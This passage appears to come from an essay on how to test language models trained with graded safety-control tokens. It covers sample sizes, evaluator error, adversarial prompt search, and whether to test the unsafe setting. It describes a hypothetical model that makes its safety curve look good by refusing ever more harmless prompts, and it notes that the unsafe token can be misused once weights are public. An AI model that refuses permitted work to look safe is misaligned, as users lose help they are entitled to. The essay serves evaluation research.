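Every row except the last describes a doubling, and the number of outputs needed to detect it grows tenfold each time the rates fall tenfold. The last row is one step of a sweep in which five targets take the rate from 1% to 2% in equal steps. The later steps need more outputs, up to about 46,000 per target, so an 80% chance of detecting each step would take nearly 200,000 outputs in all. An 80% chance of detecting all four steps would take even more. A trend test that uses all five levels together needs far fewer, but it can't show that the rate rises at every step.

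Running the same prompts at both targets can reduce the number of prompts needed, provided that the same prompts tend to fail at both. Suppose each prompt gets one output per target, and every prompt that fails at the safer target also fails at the other. If the failure rates are 1% and 2%, the results differ on only 1% of prompts, and about 780 prompts are enough. If failures at the two targets are unrelated, the number goes back to 2,300.

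Evaluator errors also matter more when harms are rare. Suppose the evaluator catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. True harm rates of 0.1% and 0.2% then appear as 1.09% and 1.18%, so halving the true rate barely changes the measured one. At the lower rate, only 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful. People can read the flagged outputs and remove the false alarms, which restores most of the contrast, but they won't find the harms the evaluator missed unless they also read a sample of the unflagged outputs.

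### Prompts that are too easy, and prompts that are too few

A request for a soup recipe will get a harmless answer at any safety level. If most prompts are like this, the harm rate is close to zero at every target and the curve is flat, just as it would be for a model that ignores its target. This is a floor effect. Maini and colleagues saw it after giving all their models standard safety training. The models then complied with similarly few harmful requests, and differences appeared only after the maths training. They describe the earlier rates as near zero, which slightly understates them, because they also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies that it started at about 10%.

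Safety targets are easier to test on prompts that can produce both harmful and harmless outputs. A tester can find these by running a pilot with no target and keeping the prompts on which the model is sometimes harmful, then draw fresh samples for the sweep across targets. If the harm rate is near 20% at one end of the range, a few hundred outputs per target can show a large effect. These rates come from difficult prompts, so they are a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would see harm.

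A lower average does not guarantee safer worst cases. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that drew out bad outputs, and published the worst ones they found. Each score is an average over many responses to one prompt:

| Worst published prompt | Ordinary pretraining | Good and bad tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information (detections per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
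| Code style (violations per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The tokens lowered the average for unprompted samples in all three tasks, but in two of them the worst prompt scored higher than the ordinary model's worst prompt. For personal information, this happened even though the average over all the prompts in the search was much lower. The code result is weaker evidence because the score included the prompt, so a badly formatted prompt raises it whatever the model writes. Extreme values from a search are also noisy. Still, these results show why a report should include the highest rate for any prompt, measured again on new samples.

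An average harm rate of 1% might mean that every prompt carries a 1% risk, or that one prompt in a hundred always gets a harmful answer. In the second case, anyone who finds that prompt can get a harmful answer every time. If the harm rate at the unsafe end falls, the average will improve even if that prompt still always gets a harmful answer.

### The model that refuses everything

The easiest way to produce a good safety curve is to refuse more often as the safety target rises. In this invented sweep, two models have exactly the same harm rates:

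| Declared safety | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful prompts, both models | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Model A | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Model B | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

When tested only on harmful prompts, both models have a perfectly ordered and proportional curve. But Model B has only learned how often to refuse, and it is useless at target 4.

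The test set therefore also needs harmless prompts, preferably each paired with a similarly worded harmful one. For example, "How do I open the lock on my own shed?" can be paired with the same question about a neighbor's shed. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "lock" will fail on the harmless one. A simple score for each target is the share of harmful prompts that got no harmful answer minus the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. Model A's score rises from 59 to 97 points over the sweep, and Model B's falls from 59 to 0.

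Maini and colleagues sampled 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and had a language model classify each reply as helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refused or fully refused. They conclude from this test that safety pretraining did not increase refusals, though in their introduction they concede a modest loss of helpfulness. The test is too small to settle the matter. If two models each refuse about 10% of 300 requests, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an increase of three or four points.

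Compliant but unhelpful replies should have their own curve, because a vague answer keeps harm scores low as well as a refusal does, and counting only refusals would miss it.

Sam and colleagues added a fifth class for replies that stop when the model writes the harmfulness tag, and note that a service could replace them with a standard refusal. A tester should count these replies as refusals, because dropping them would make the model look more helpful than it is, especially at the safest settings, where they may be most common.

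### Should a sweep include the unsafe end?

A full sweep asks the model for its most harmful output, and developers may reasonably hesitate to do that.

The unsafe setting is worth testing because low harm at the safe setting alone doesn't show that the target caused it, and a run with no target is a poor comparison for a model always trained with one. Testing the unsafe setting also lets the developer measure how much harm someone could do by misusing the control. If the training data contained labelled bad text, the unsafe setting exists even if nobody tests it, and once the weights are public, anyone can put the bad token in front of a prompt.

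However, the test itself creates harmful text, which someone has to store and people may have to read in order to score it. This is unpleasant but manageable for insults, but if a test succeeds in producing working instructions for building a weapon, even one output can be dangerous. Anyone who sees the published curve also learns that the model can be asked for such text. These problems are worse with a graded control than with a pair of tokens, because a graded control needs training examples at every level of harm and gives misusers finer control. Some developers may conclude that it is better to have no unsafe setting, although the result for models trained only on the safest text suggests that this also has a drawback.

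Several partial tests avoid most of the danger. The tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to existing harmful texts under the two targets. This generates no new text, but it doesn't show how the model's own outputs would change. The tester can also stop the sweep at a middle level, where the text is rude but not dangerous, which leaves the top of the range untested. Or the developer can train the same kind of control on a harmless property, such as code style in Korbak and colleagues' code task. A program full of style violations hurts nobody, so a tester can run both ends of the range freely. A working control for code style makes it more plausible that the method works for toxicity, but doesn't prove it.

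The choice should depend on how much harm a single output could do. For toxicity, a private test of the whole range seems justified, provided the tester deletes the texts after scoring and publishes only the scores. For dangerous instructions, the tester should use only probabilities on existing text and stand-ins, and accept a less certain result. In both cases, a service that accepts safety targets from users can filter unsafe targets out of their input, and a tester can check that filter without generating any harmful text.
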